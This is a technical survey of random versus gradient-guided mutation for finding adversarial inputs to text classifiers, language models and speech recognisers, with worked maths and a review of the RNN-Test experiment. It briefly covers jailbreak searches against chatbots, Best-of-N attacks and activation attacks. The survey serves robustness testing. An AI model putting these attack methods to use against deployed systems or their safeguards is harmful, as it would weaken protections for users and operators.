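# Random and targeted mutation in the search for adversarial inputs to text and speech models

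## How random and targeted searches work and how their results are measured

An adversarial input is a text, recording or image changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model fails on it even though the model handled the original correctly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the earliest known cases to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had demonstrated them against spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks. Testers now look for adversarial inputs to text classifiers, chatbots and speech recognisers, which turn speech into text. They can change an original at random and test the result, or use the model's responses to choose the changes.

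In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) tested a neural classifier that sorted news into four subjects. Given a sentence reporting that the township of Soweto "marks its 100th birthday on Tuesday in a mood of optimism", the classifier correctly chose World with 57% confidence. A random letter swap might turn "Tuesday" into "Tuesdky". The full sentence has 78 letters, each of which could become any of 51 other upper- or lower-case letters, so a random search picks one of 3,978 possible swaps without considering its effect. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead calculated which change would most increase the classifier's error. They changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, and the classifier moved the item to Sci/Tech with 95% confidence.

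Their calculation used the model's gradient. A classifier has a loss, *J*, a number that grows as the probability of the right label shrinks, and the gradient gives the rate at which *J* would rise for a very small change in each number of the input. Suppose a program writes each letter as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that letter's place. Swapping letter *a* for letter *b* then moves the 1, and the estimated rise in the loss is

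∂*J*/∂*x*(*b*) − ∂*J*/∂*x*(*a*),

the rate for the new letter minus the rate for the old one. A single run of the model forwards and a single run backwards yield this estimate for all 3,978 swaps, where exact values would take a run apiece. It remains an estimate, because moving a 1 from one place to another is hardly a very small change. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of 50 replacements for each token (a word or piece of a word, the unit a language model reads). They then ran the model on every candidate and kept the worst, provided it did more harm than the original token.

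The vocabulary comes largely from software testing. In fuzzing, which dates back to 1988, a program feeds many generated inputs to software and checks for crashes. *Fuzzing Frameworks for Server-side Web Applications* (2024) describes the usual loop, in which the fuzzer picks a seed from a stock of inputs, mutates it, runs the software on the result, and stores the new input if the run produced an error or something else of interest. For text and speech models, a seed input is the original text or recording that a tester changes. A random mutation is a change chosen without feedback from the model under test, while a targeted mutation is one that the search chooses or keeps because of such feedback. Both terms appear in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), whose tool starts with random mutation and switches to targeted mutation when random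 changes stop exercising new parts of the network.

### What a search can learn from the model

A tester who mutates inputs at random looks at the results to count failures, but doesn't use them to choose the next mutation. The search is still random if the tester stops at the first failure, because they draw every mutation up to that point in the same way.

The least informative feedback that can guide a search is whether an input passes or fails. NIST calls methods that use only this result decision-based. One of them takes random steps along the boundary between two labels and rejects those that land on the wrong side. Output scores, such as a classifier's probabilities, are more informative because they let the search detect when a change brings the input closer to a failure without changing the label. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses the score 1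 − *P*(correct label), which for the Soweto sentence starts at 0.43 and ends at 0.95 or higher. Gradients are more informative still because they indicate promising changes before the search has tried any, but computing them requires access to the model's parameters.

A search can also use a network's internal states as feedback. A tester can record which units respond to each input and favour inputs that activate units no earlier test has reached. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the simplest version of this measure, neuron coverage, as the share of units whose output has exceeded a threshold on at least one test input. The measure favours novel inputs, but whether those are also the inputs on which the model fails is an empirical question.

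The terms "black-box" and "white-box" do not correspond to random and targeted search. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) uses them to classify fuzzers by how much they observe in each run, and NIST uses them to classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A black-box search is targeted if it uses the model's output scores to guide its mutations, and an attacker who has all of the model's parameters can still mutate inputs at random.

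A search that uses random numbers can still be targeted. *Square Attack* (2019), a method for images, uses a scheme that it credits to Rastrigin (1963), which draws a random update and adds it to the current input only if it improves the objective. Because the objective guides the selection, this kind of search belongs with the targeted methods. So do genetic algorithms, which keep a population of changed inputs, alter them at random and breed from the best. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the genetic option in Huang and colleagues' tool builds on random sampling and then selects by a fitness function tied to coverage.

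A search labelled random may still use the model to choose its changes. Yoo and colleagues include a variant called RAND, which goes through the words of a text in random order but still picks the replacement for each word that raises the score most. RAND therefore shows how much the order in which words are replaced contributes, and it is not a random baseline. An early version of Huang and colleagues' tool, described in *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), changed images by gradient steps of random size and number, but the direction of the steps came from the model.

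"Targeted" has a second meaning, which is more common in security research. NIST calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. A better name for the first kind is a goal-specific attack. In the standard example for speech, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that a recogniser produced a phrase of their choosing. They counted a success only if the transcript matched that phrase exactly. They had little interest in smaller errors, remarking that a misspelling such as "sentense" does an adversary little good, though a tester who wants to know how reliable a recogniser is may well count it.

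The two distinctions are independent. A gradient search can look for any error, as in the Soweto example, or for one chosen phrase. Random mutation could also target a chosen phrase by drawing mutations until the phrase appeared, but the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with their length, so the search would take too long to be practical.

The space a search must cover is usually enormous. Yoo and colleagues calculate that if each word in a text of *W* words has *T* possible substitutes, word replacement can produce (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 changed versions. The 16-word Soweto sentence, with ten substitutes per word, has about 46 quadrillion. Yoo and colleagues criticize earlier work because researchers who introduced new search methods often changed the permitted edits at the same time, so nobody could tell whether a higher success rate came from a better search or from looser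 rules. Comparisons of random and targeted mutation are likewise meaningful only if both methods may make the same edits and the reader knows how many attempts each had.

### The size of a change

Finding adversarial inputs is trivial without a limit on the size of the change, since anyone can change a model's answer by substituting a different text. Researchers measure this size in several ways, which give conflicting results.

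Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. The edit distance from "mood" to "mooP" is 1. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1, which is 0.25 in this example. The L0 distance counts the positions at which two strings differ, so an extra letter near the start of a word can shift everything after it and be counted several times.

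The share of words changed is a coarser measure. In the Soweto sentence, the capital P alters one word in 16, or about 6%, but only one character in 98. A 5% limit on characters therefore allows a very different amount of change from a 5% limit on words. If each letter has a 5% chance of replacement, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of such words are changed. Chan and colleagues' results for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fit this pattern. Randomly replacing 5% of characters raised its average loss from 3.92 to 6.10, while randomly replacing 5% of tokens raised it only to 4.81. Misspelt words also break up into unfamiliar tokens, which explains part of the gap.

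Neither count measures whether an edit changes the text's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" is a single edit, but the model should change its answer. They therefore required each replacement word to be the same part of speech as the original and close to it in a numerical representation of word meanings. Such rules are part of the stated limit on edits, just as a maximum count is.

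Sound and images are lists of numbers, and changes to them are usually measured with norms. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. If four samples of a recording change by 3, −4, 0 and 0, the L2 norm is 5 and the L-infinity norm is 4. The two norms can differ much more over longer inputs. Changing every sample by 1 in one second of speech, at the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, gives an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 126. Adding a click that changes a single sample by 126 gives about the same L2 norm, but an L-infinity norm of 126. Huang and colleagues' tool accepts a changed input as valid only if its L2 distance from its seed is within a limit set by the user.

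For speech, researchers often prefer a ratio to a distance, because a disturbance that is plain in a whisper may vanish under a shout. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

20 · log10(signal amplitude ÷ noise amplitude).

At 20 dB the speech has ten times the amplitude of the noise, at 40 dB a hundred times, and each further 6 dB roughly doubles the ratio. The amplitudes are normally root-mean-square averages over the recording. Carlini and Wagner instead divided the peak of the disturbance by the peak of the original, which makes their figures negative. Their first method needed a mean distortion of −31 dB, which corresponds to a disturbance whose peak is about one thirty-fifth of the original's. A single click and a continuous hiss with the same peak get the same value on their scale, although the click has a far lower average amplitude. Decibel figures from different papers can be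 compared only if the papers use the same convention.

### What counts as a failure

The obvious test of an attack on a classifier is whether the label changes from right to wrong. Some researchers also consider how confident the model is in the wrong label. Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted their success rate against this confidence, because an attack that takes a model from 51% confidence in the right label to 51% in the wrong one has changed its output very little.

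A speech recogniser produces a whole transcript, which is usually scored by word error rate, the number of replaced, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. This rate doesn't reflect how much an error matters. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* describes a harmless mistake in which "I'm taking a walk in Central Park" is transcribed as "I am taking a walk in Central Park". With one replaced word and one added word against seven, the error rate is 29%. Losing the word "not" from a seven-word command would give an error rate of only 14%. Some studies also use BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a correct text, with higher scores being better.

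Language models that continue a text have no single right answer, and for them researchers measure how well the model predicts the words that actually follow. If it gives each successive token *y_t* the probability *p*(*y_t*), the average negative log-likelihood over *T* tokens is

−(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*(*y_t*),

and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 50 means that the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. GPT-2's loss of 3.92 on clean text is a perplexity of about 50. With 5% of tokens replaced at random the figure is about 122, and with gradient-guided replacements at up to 5% of positions, about 217. These numbers need some care. Where the replaced words themselves count in the average, perplexity must rise even for a perfect model, because a random word in the middle of a sentence really is improbable. Perplexity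 also has no natural line between pass and fail, so a researcher who wants a success rate has to draw one.

A mutation's apparent effect can depend on the measure used. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of tokens at random, GPT-2's output differed from its original output by a normalised edit distance of 0.58, and the perplexity was roughly 5,300. When they replaced 30% of words instead, the edit distance was nearly the same, at 0.57, but the perplexity was roughly 1,600.

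Searches against chatbots often look for a harmful answer to a request that the model should refuse. Another language model usually judges whether the answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four such judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that, across different attacks, target models and subjects, their accuracy was on average little better than chance. People labelled only answers that a fifth automated judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the flat refusals that any judge gets right, so accuracy over all answers would be higher. But reported success rates are based on the answers marked as harmful, so errors on those answers affect the rates directly.

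### Rates, and repeated tries at one seed

*RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses "generation rate" to mean the share of seeds in the test set for which a method produces a changed input that it counts as adversarial. Random word replacement scored 100% on the paper's language model because a word can always be replaced. "Generation rate" could also mean the number of changed inputs made and tested per unit of time or computation, but "throughput" is a better name for that. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded on every pair of recording and chosen phrase they tried, but a single result took about an hour on one graphics card.

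Success rates can also mislead if the denominator is unclear. Suppose a tester makes 20 changed versions of each of 100 seeds, and 60 of the 2,000 versions cause a failure, all from the same six seeds. The success rate is 3% of inputs or 6% of seeds. Success at *N* attempts is the share of seeds for which at least one of *N* attempts makes the model fail.

For random mutation at a single seed this quantity has a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that one random change makes the model fail. If 40 of the 3,978 letter swaps in the Soweto sentence altered its label, *p* would be about 1%. The chance that one try misses is 1 − *p*. Since the draws are independent, the chance that *N* tries all miss is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one failure is

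1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten tries and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in 100 tries. To reach 95%, the tester needs just under 300 tries, found by solving 0.99^*N* = 0.05 for *N* = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99.

The mean number of tries needed to find the first failure, *M*, includes one try that the tester always makes. With probability 1 − *p*, that try finds no failure and the tester needs another *M* tries on average, so *M* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*M*, which gives *M* = 1/*p*. For *p* = 1%, the mean is 100 tries. Half of all searches finish by the 69th try, but a minority of long searches raise the mean.

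The formula holds for independent draws from a single seed. It does not describe a targeted search, where each attempt builds on the last. Using an average *p* for a whole test set also gives the wrong result, because success rates differ between seeds.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 200 as harmful, and its errors are independent. After 500 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92%, and the tester then records a success against a model that never failed. Real errors tend to repeat on similar answers, so this chance grows more slowly. Even so, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts at a request, owed a disproportionate share of its reported successes to false positives.

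## A linear classifier worked by hand: why a random change rarely alters the answer

The gap between random and targeted mutation is easiest to calculate and check for a linear classifier, though no working speech recogniser is this simple. Suppose a classifier decides whether one second of audio, with *d* = 16,000 samples, contains a certain word. It multiplies each sample in *x* by a fixed weight in *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and answers yes if the total, *w·x* + *b*, is positive.

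Suppose the seed recording has 16,000 samples and a score of 16,000, and every weight is +1 or −1. A tester who knows the weights can move each sample by one unit in the direction that lowers the score. Each move lowers the score by 1, so together they bring it to zero. If the tester instead tosses a coin to choose each sample's direction, the rises and drops in the score mostly cancel. The sum of 16,000 such tosses has a standard deviation of √16,000, or about 126, so the random change typically moves the score by less than 1% of the distance to zero. For one standard deviation to equal that distance, every sample would have to move by about 126 units.

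The same holds for any weights. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface at right angles to *w*. The seed lies at a distance *r* = |*w·x* + *b*| ÷ |*w*| from it, where |*w*| is the L2 norm of the weights. A step of length *r* along *w*, towards the boundary, changes the score by *r*|*w*| and so brings it to zero. A slightly longer step changes the answer, but it produces an adversarial input only if the true answer stays the same. When the classifier and the true rule are both linear, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the condition that the seed must lie further from the true rule's boundary than from the classifier's.

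For a random step of length *s*, add independent normal noise with standard deviation *s*/√*d* to each sample. The total length is then within about half a percent of *s*. The change in the score is a sum of *d* independent normal terms, with standard deviation *s*|*w*|/√*d*. The answer changes if the score falls by more than *r*|*w*|, and the chance of that is

Φ(−*r*√*d* / *s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The size of the weights cancels out.

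| Length of the random noise | Excess over the smallest adversarial change | Chance that the answer changes | Mean number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10*r* | 20 dB | 6 × 10^−37 | 2 × 10^36 |
| *r*√*d*/3, about 42*r* | 32.5 dB | 0.13% | 740 |
| *r*√*d*/2, about 63*r* | 36 dB | 2.3% | 44 |
| *r*√*d*, about 126*r* | 42 dB | 16% | 6 |

Increasing the noise from 42*r* to 63*r* adds only 3.5 dB but makes failures 17 times as common, so a success rate for random noise means little without the noise level. As the noise gets louder, the chance of failure levels off and never exceeds 50%, because half of all random directions raise the score. The ratio √*d* grows with the length of the recording, and for ten seconds of audio it is 400, or 52 dB.

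### Limits on the largest change

Many testers limit the L-infinity norm of the change instead of its total length. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) based its argument on this case. If every sample moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score shifts by ε|*w*|₁, where |*w*|₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. That shift can grow in proportion to the number of samples while the L-infinity norm stays at ε. If coin tosses decide the direction of each move instead, the shift has a standard deviation of ε|*w*|₂, where |*w*|₂ is the L2 norm of the weights. The targeted shift is therefore |*w*|₁ ÷ |*w*|₂ times the standard deviation of the random one.

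This ratio is √*d* when all the weights have the same size and 1 when only one sample counts, because there are then no changes to coordinate across samples. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) showed in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* that the ratio approaches 0.8√*d* for weights in a random direction, which is about 101 for the second of audio. They then looked for the noise level at which 1.5% of random draws change the label. Using a constant fitted to a linear classifier of handwritten digits, they also accurately predicted this level for VGG-19, a deep image network, on 200 photographs.

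Franceschi and colleagues also consider noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose all of the classifier's weight lies in a frequency band that takes up a tenth of the spectrum. Noise confined to that band spreads over only 1,600 dimensions, so the ratio falls from 126 to 40. A tester who knows which frequencies carry speech can therefore use noise that is 10 dB quieter to the same effect, without any feedback from the model.

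### Curved boundaries

The boundaries of neural networks curve, and random noise travels far enough for even a slight curve to matter. Noise of length 126*r* moves almost entirely parallel to the boundary and gains only about *r* towards it. If the inputs with the right answer fill a ball of radius *R*, a step of length *s* parallel to the boundary brings the boundary closer by about *s*²/(2*R*), which for this noise equals *r* when *R* is about 8,000*r*. The boundary would look flat from the seed, yet the chance of a failure rises from 16% to about 50%. If the boundary curves away by the same amount, the chance drops to 2.3%.

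Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √*d* result still holds, up to constants, if the boundary is smooth and bends little enough. They measure bending by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where that ball is smallest. For noise in a single random direction, this radius must be at least 5*dr*, or 80,000*r* for the second of audio, and their constants make the requirement stricter still. The condition applies only to the boundaries between the seed's class and nearby classes, and it allows sharp corners where several boundaries meet. They test both directions along a random line, so the chance of a failure at distance *r*√*d* is 32%, compared with 16% for noise in one direction.

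They also studied a method that draws *m* directions at random and then searches for the best change that combines them. The required length is about *r*√(*d*/*m*). With 160 random directions out of 16,000, that is 10*r*. Unguided noise of that length practically never succeeds, so a little feedback evidently helps a lot, even when the directions are random.

Fawzi and colleagues compared this formula with four image classifiers, on 1,000 images each. The measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one for values of *m* from a quarter down to a hundredth of *d*. The agreement is close, but the smallest *m* they tested was still well above *m* = 1, the purely random case. They also did not measure the curvature that the theorem limits, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional sections of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat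 away from the corners. Applying the result to speech is an extrapolation from images.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found strongly non-linear behaviour even very close to an input, and more of it along a gradient-based adversarial direction than along a random one. This contradicts the 2014 paper's assumption that a network is nearly linear around each input. The √*d* argument is less affected because it needs the boundary to be nearly flat but doesn't need the score to be nearly linear between the input and the boundary.

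### What failures in noise reveal about the nearest failure

The formula also works backwards. If a tester knows how often random noise makes a linear classifier fail, the distance to the nearest failure follows. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write it as

*r* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, μ is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, *r* is 0.23. In three dimensions a typical noisy copy lies only 0.17 from the original. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image it lies 5.54 away, so an error rate of 1% at that distance implies a failure more than 20 times closer.

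For the second of audio, the corresponding factor is 54, or about 35 dB. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, it must have an adversarial input at about 55 dB.

To see whether neural networks behave this way, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of copies of each test image failed, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest failure. For most images, the distance to that failure was close to the linear prediction. The estimate can still be far off for an individual seed. For example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest image with that label would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about ten times closer than the estimate, so the rare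 failures found with noise were not a guide to the nearest one.

A second result in the paper holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model's error rate in the noise, μ, is below one half, then at least half of the noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. For a given μ, a flat boundary keeps the noisy inputs farthest from failure. The theorem covers only noisy inputs and does not limit how far the clean seed can be from a failure.

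Even a modest error rate in a noise test suggests that much smaller adversarial changes exist. A test without failures is weaker evidence against such changes. Doubling *r* in the linear model lowers an error rate of 1% to about one in 600,000. A thousand noisy copies would then almost certainly produce no failures, even though an adversarial change with one twenty-seventh of the noise's amplitude would still exist.

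Noise tests can also expose a failed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for image classifiers that earlier work had shown to obstruct gradient searches without removing the failures. None improved accuracy on images with random noise. The inventors would have had a warning if they had run this test, because hiding gradients does not protect a classifier from random noise.

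But training a classifier to resist small targeted changes can make it less accurate under other kinds of change. One handwritten-digit classifier, trained on adversarial inputs, resisted small L-infinity changes, apparently by rounding pixels towards black or white. In one random-noise test it scored 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinarily trained model. For small colour photographs, the same kind of training cut accuracy under a severe loss of contrast from 86% to 55%. A tester who ran only targeted searches for small changes would have missed both losses.

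### Counting word swaps

A word is either replaced or left alone, so text cannot be changed by small steps in a chosen direction. Random and targeted changes can instead be compared by counting the possible versions of a text. A text of 20 words with ten permitted substitutes for each has 200 versions with one word replaced, 19,000 with two, and 1.14 million with three. If the classifier fails on exactly one of the versions with three words replaced, a tester who draws from them at random needs 1.14 million tries on average to find it.

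A greedy search tries all 200 single swaps and keeps the one that most lowers the score for the right answer. It then tries the 190 swaps of the remaining words, keeps the best, and tries 180 more, for a total of 570 queries. If the score is a sum with one contribution from each word, greedy search always finds the best combination of three swaps, because that combination consists of the three largest drops at different words. Its advantage over random drawing depends on how rare failures are. If 2,000 of the 1.14 million versions caused a failure, random drawing would also need 570 tries on average.

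Greedy search relies on partial changes moving the score. If the score doesn't change until all three critical swaps are in place, the search has to choose its first two swaps at random. The chance that both belong to the critical three is 3/200 × 2/190, or one in 6,333, and each attempt takes 570 queries. On average the search needs 3.6 million queries, three times as many as random drawing.

Following the score can even lead a search away from a successful change. Suppose the right answer starts with a score of 2 and the model fails if that score drops below 0. Swaps C, D and E lower it by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Swaps A and B each raise it by 0.5 alone but lower it by 3 together, and no other swap makes much difference. Greedy search picks C, D and E, stops at a score of 0.8, and never tries A with B. A random set of three swaps has a one in 6,333 chance of containing both, so random drawing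 takes about 6,300 tries on average to succeed.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) made this dependence precise. It proved that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every classifier. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best attainable score if changing a word never helps more after other changes than it would have helped before them. A and B break this condition, since each is useless until the other is in place.

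The rule provably holds for only two very simple networks. One is a convolutional classifier with non-overlapping windows and non-negative output weights, provided the search uses only replacements that raise the filters' responses. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit and positive weights. Modern language models are very different from both. Even where the guarantee applies, 63% of the best score may not be enough to cross the decision boundary.

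Gradients are also less reliable for words than for sound, because a substitute word can lie far from the original in the model's numerical representation. Chan and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2 by replacing tokens at up to 30% of positions. Random tokens gave a loss of 8.52. Testing only the token that the gradient ranked highest raised the loss to 8.91. Running the model on the top 100 candidates raised it to 11.65, so most of the attack's strength came from trying out the candidates.

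### Theory for symbols and language models

A version of the square-root law holds for discrete inputs. Theorists use average sensitivity, which is the expected number of positions in a random string of *n* zeros and ones where a flip would change the answer. Dividing it by *n* gives the chance that one random flip changes the answer. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), average sensitivity grows in proportion to *n* for parity (whether the number of ones is odd) but only as √*n* for majority. For majority, the chance that a random flip changes the answer therefore shrinks as 1/√*n*.

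A majority vote is a linear classifier with equal weights. Suppose 10,000 voters split 5,040 to 4,960. Changing 41 votes on the winning side reverses the result. If a tester changes 41 votes at random, the result reverses only if all of them come from the winning side, and the chance of that is about 6 in 10 trillion.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) argues that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are biased towards functions of low average sensitivity. A single random edit would seldom change the output of a model with that bias, though a well-chosen group of edits might still do so. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that almost every transformer has, at every sufficiently large input length, some inputs for which changing any single symbol leaves the output the same. The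 proof guarantees only polynomially many such inputs among exponentially many, so it does not show that typical texts have this property. Both results concern strings of bits, which are very different from natural language.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, give a discrete counterpart to Ford and colleagues' theorem. It applies when *n* positions are filled at random, each independently of the others, as when a tester randomly replaces words one by one in a seed. If 1% of the resulting texts are failures, their bound implies that at least half lie within 2.3√*n* replacements of a failure. For 10,000 words that is 230 replacements, or 2.3% of the text. For 20 words it is more than half the text, so the bound is no use to a tester. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that, under the same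 independence, an algorithm can find these nearby failures in polynomial time.

The geometric picture fits language models better when the attacker can change their internal activations, which are continuous numbers. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) found that an attacker who alters the activations of a single token can control up to about 100 tokens of output. Attacks that changed the tokens themselves were much weaker, but they controlled a similar amount of output per bit of input the attacker could change. The paper takes this as evidence that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the sizes of the input and output spaces. On that view, models that receive sound or images directly as activations would be more exposed than models that read only text.

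Random edits can also be used to prove that no adversarial input exists near a given text, but only for a system built to allow such a proof. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes resistance to the worst permitted attack from stability, meaning how little the output distribution shifts under small changes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive a guarantee of the first kind by averaging a safety detector's output over many randomly altered copies of a text. Two texts that differ in only a few tokens produce largely overlapping sets of copies, so their averages cannot differ much. For a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested on harmful requests, the proven safe distance averaged 2.02 token substitutions. The guarantee covers the averaged detector, not GPT-4o's single output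 on an unaltered text.

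## A language model, a spell checker and a speech recogniser: one experiment with random and gradient-based changes

RNN-Test is a tool for testing recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. Guo and colleagues described it in 2019, extended the experiment in 2021 and later published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language models, so we can learn little about current systems from the scores. The experiment is still useful because it compared random and gradient-based changes on both text and speech.

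Guo and colleagues tested three main models. The first was a small language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, to predict the next word. The second was a spell checker that reads a misspelt sentence character by character and writes a corrected one. The third was Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked. The seeds were 25 sentences for the language model, 160 misspelt sentences for the spell checker and 20 recordings for the recogniser, and the researchers ran every method three times on the same seeds. They used a fourth model, which classified handwritten digits, only for a comparison with Huang and colleagues' tool.

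### How the search chooses a change

The language model is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network that stores two lists of numbers at each step *t*. The cell state *c_t* holds the memory, and the hidden state *h_t* is the output that the network uses for its predictions and passes to the next step. Normally *h_t* rises when *c_t* or the previous hidden state rises. RNN-Test looks for inputs that break this pattern. It picks a step at random and computes the gradient of

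Σ (*h*_(*t*−1) + *c_t* − *h_t*),

where the sum runs over the network's layers. Moving the input along this gradient pushes the first two states up and the third down. Guo and colleagues expected the inconsistency to spread through the network and cause errors. Unlike the search in *HotFlip*, this one never uses the right answer.

The language model reads only from left to right, so replacing word *t* cannot affect the hidden state at step *t* − 1. The first term therefore does not affect which word the search chooses for position *t*, and only the other two do.

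RNN-Test also adds a few internal values whose range earlier inputs have not fully covered. One version takes these values from the hidden states and the other from the cell states.

For speech, RNN-Test adds the resulting change directly to the recording. Text needs another step because the network represents each word or character as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a move along the gradient usually ends between the embeddings of real words. RNN-Test therefore multiplies the gradient by 1, then 2, then 3, up to a set limit, and finds the nearest real word each time. It stops as soon as that word differs from the original.

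Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with the original word at (0, 0) and two other words at (0, 1) and (3, 0). If each move adds a gradient of (0.6, 0.1), the first two moves end at (0.6, 0.1) and (1.2, 0.2), where the original is still the nearest word. The third ends at (1.8, 0.3), which is closest to (3, 0), so the search picks that word even though (0, 1) is much nearer to the original. With a limit of two moves, the search would have ended without a replacement.

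The random baseline replaces one randomly chosen word or character with another drawn at random, or adds Gaussian noise to a recording. RNN-Test also changes only one word or character at a random position, so on text the two methods differ only in how they choose the replacement.

Guo and colleagues also adapted two older gradient methods to the same procedure. The first, based on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), raises the model's loss. The second, based on DLFuzz, a testing tool for image networks, lowers the score of the model's first choice, raises the scores of the runners-up and is meant to increase neuron coverage.

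### Damage to the three models

| Model and measure | Unchanged | Random | RNN-Test, hidden states | RNN-Test, cell states | FGSM-based | DLFuzz-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model: perplexity | 150.46 | 229.97 | 285.13 | 277.44 | 240.07 | 233.35 |
| Language model: generation rate | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.78% | 93.59% |
| Spell checker: word error | 5.63 | 7.10 | 7.40 | 7.49 | 7.19 | 7.07 |
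| Spell checker: BLEU | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.826 |
| Spell checker: success rate | – | 64.58% | 73.61% | 76.39% | 73.61% | 73.61% |
| Recogniser: word error | 5.50 | 5.35 | 8.10 | 7.80 | 6.65 | 6.18 |
| Recogniser: BLEU | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.703 | 0.720 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Recogniser: success rate | – | 40.67% | 100% | 100% | 90.00% | 67.50% |

The paper calls its error figures word error rates, but they are probably average numbers of errors per transcript rather than percentages. Nearly all the figures for speech are multiples of 0.05, as averages of whole numbers over 20 recordings would be. If they are averages of this kind, the recogniser made 110 errors across the 20 unchanged recordings, an average of 107 across the noisy ones and 162 under the best search.

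Dividing the damage from random changes by the damage from the best version of RNN-Test puts the three models on one scale. For the language model, the share is

(229.97 − 150.46) ÷ (285.13 − 150.46) = 79.51 ÷ 134.67,

or about 59%. For the spell checker it is 1.47 ÷ 1.86, or about 79%. For speech, random noise achieved none of the damage, since the error figure fell by 0.15 while the best search raised it by 2.60.

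These shares depend somewhat on the measure used and on the search that random mutation is compared with. Using average loss instead of perplexity raises the language model's share from 59% to 66%. On the spell checker, a search that used only cell-state coverage beat the full tool, with an error figure of 8.00, and comparing random mutation with that search lowers the random share to 62%.

Random replacement came even closer to matching the older gradient methods. It did 89% as much damage as the FGSM-based method on the language model and 94% as much on the spell checker, where it also did slightly more damage than the DLFuzz-based method. Guo and colleagues got a similar result in the 2019 version of the experiment, which used somewhat different test data. There, random replacement raised the language model's perplexity from 157.76 to 253.20, while a search that increased the loss raised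 it only to 245.05.

### Why random changes did better on text than on speech

A tester can change a sound's volume slightly, but can only change a word by replacing it with another. Guo and colleagues based their language model on *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014), which uses a Penn Treebank vocabulary of 10,000 words. A random draw therefore picks one of 9,999 replacements. Most of them make no sense in the sentence, so almost any draw does some damage. The search can improve on a random draw only by finding a word that is especially harmful.

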